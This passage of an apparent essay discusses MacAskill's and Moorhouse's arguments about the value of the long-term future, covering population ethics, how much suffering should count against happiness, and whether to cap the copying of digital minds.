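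### How much of the future's value is at stake?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving a future in which humanity survives may matter about as much as making sure it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. Removing the risk would gain 2% of the best future's value, while raising the share achieved from 10% to 100% would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. These numbers are close to his own views, but he doubts that anyone can improve the quality of the future as easily as they can reduce the risk.

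Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use population ethics as an example of how a pleasant future could still miss most of its potential. With fixed resources, they write, the best future on the total view might contain vast numbers of beings at comparatively low welfare, and a small population with excellent lives would lose almost all of the value. On critical-level and variable-value views, the vast population could be the one that loses almost all of the value. They think the value of a future is like a product of many factors, so one bad mistake can ruin a future in which everything else goes right.

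This is harder to accept than it sounds because of how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value. If one future is more than twice as good as another, a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction is better than getting the worse one for certain. On the total view, the sparse future has only about 7% of the value of the best population on the logarithmic curve, so a one-in-ten chance of that population, with no digital minds otherwise, would be better than a certainty of 50 billion excellent lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, for instance because it imposes a large risk on other people.

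The stakes also depend on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. MacAskill estimates, in unpublished work, that it should count roughly four to ten times as much after allowing for moral uncertainty. If it counts four times as much and 2% of the minds in each future have a welfare of −20, the crowded future is worth −6.2 trillion and the sparse one +4.8 trillion. At that weight, the crowded future has positive value only if fewer than about 1.2% of its minds are that miserable.

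MacAskill would like society to reach a state in which it faces little risk of catastrophe, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. He lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open, and Bostrom and Shulman likewise advise against making too many permanent choices early. This favours starting with a cap, because a government that later becomes convinced of the total view can raise it, whereas a government that regrets open copying would have to shut down trillions of minds or wait for them to die out. On the total view, the delay means losing the welfare of the minds who would have lived in the meantime. The cap may also be hard to end, because an authority that can inspect every computer in the world might not want to give up that power.
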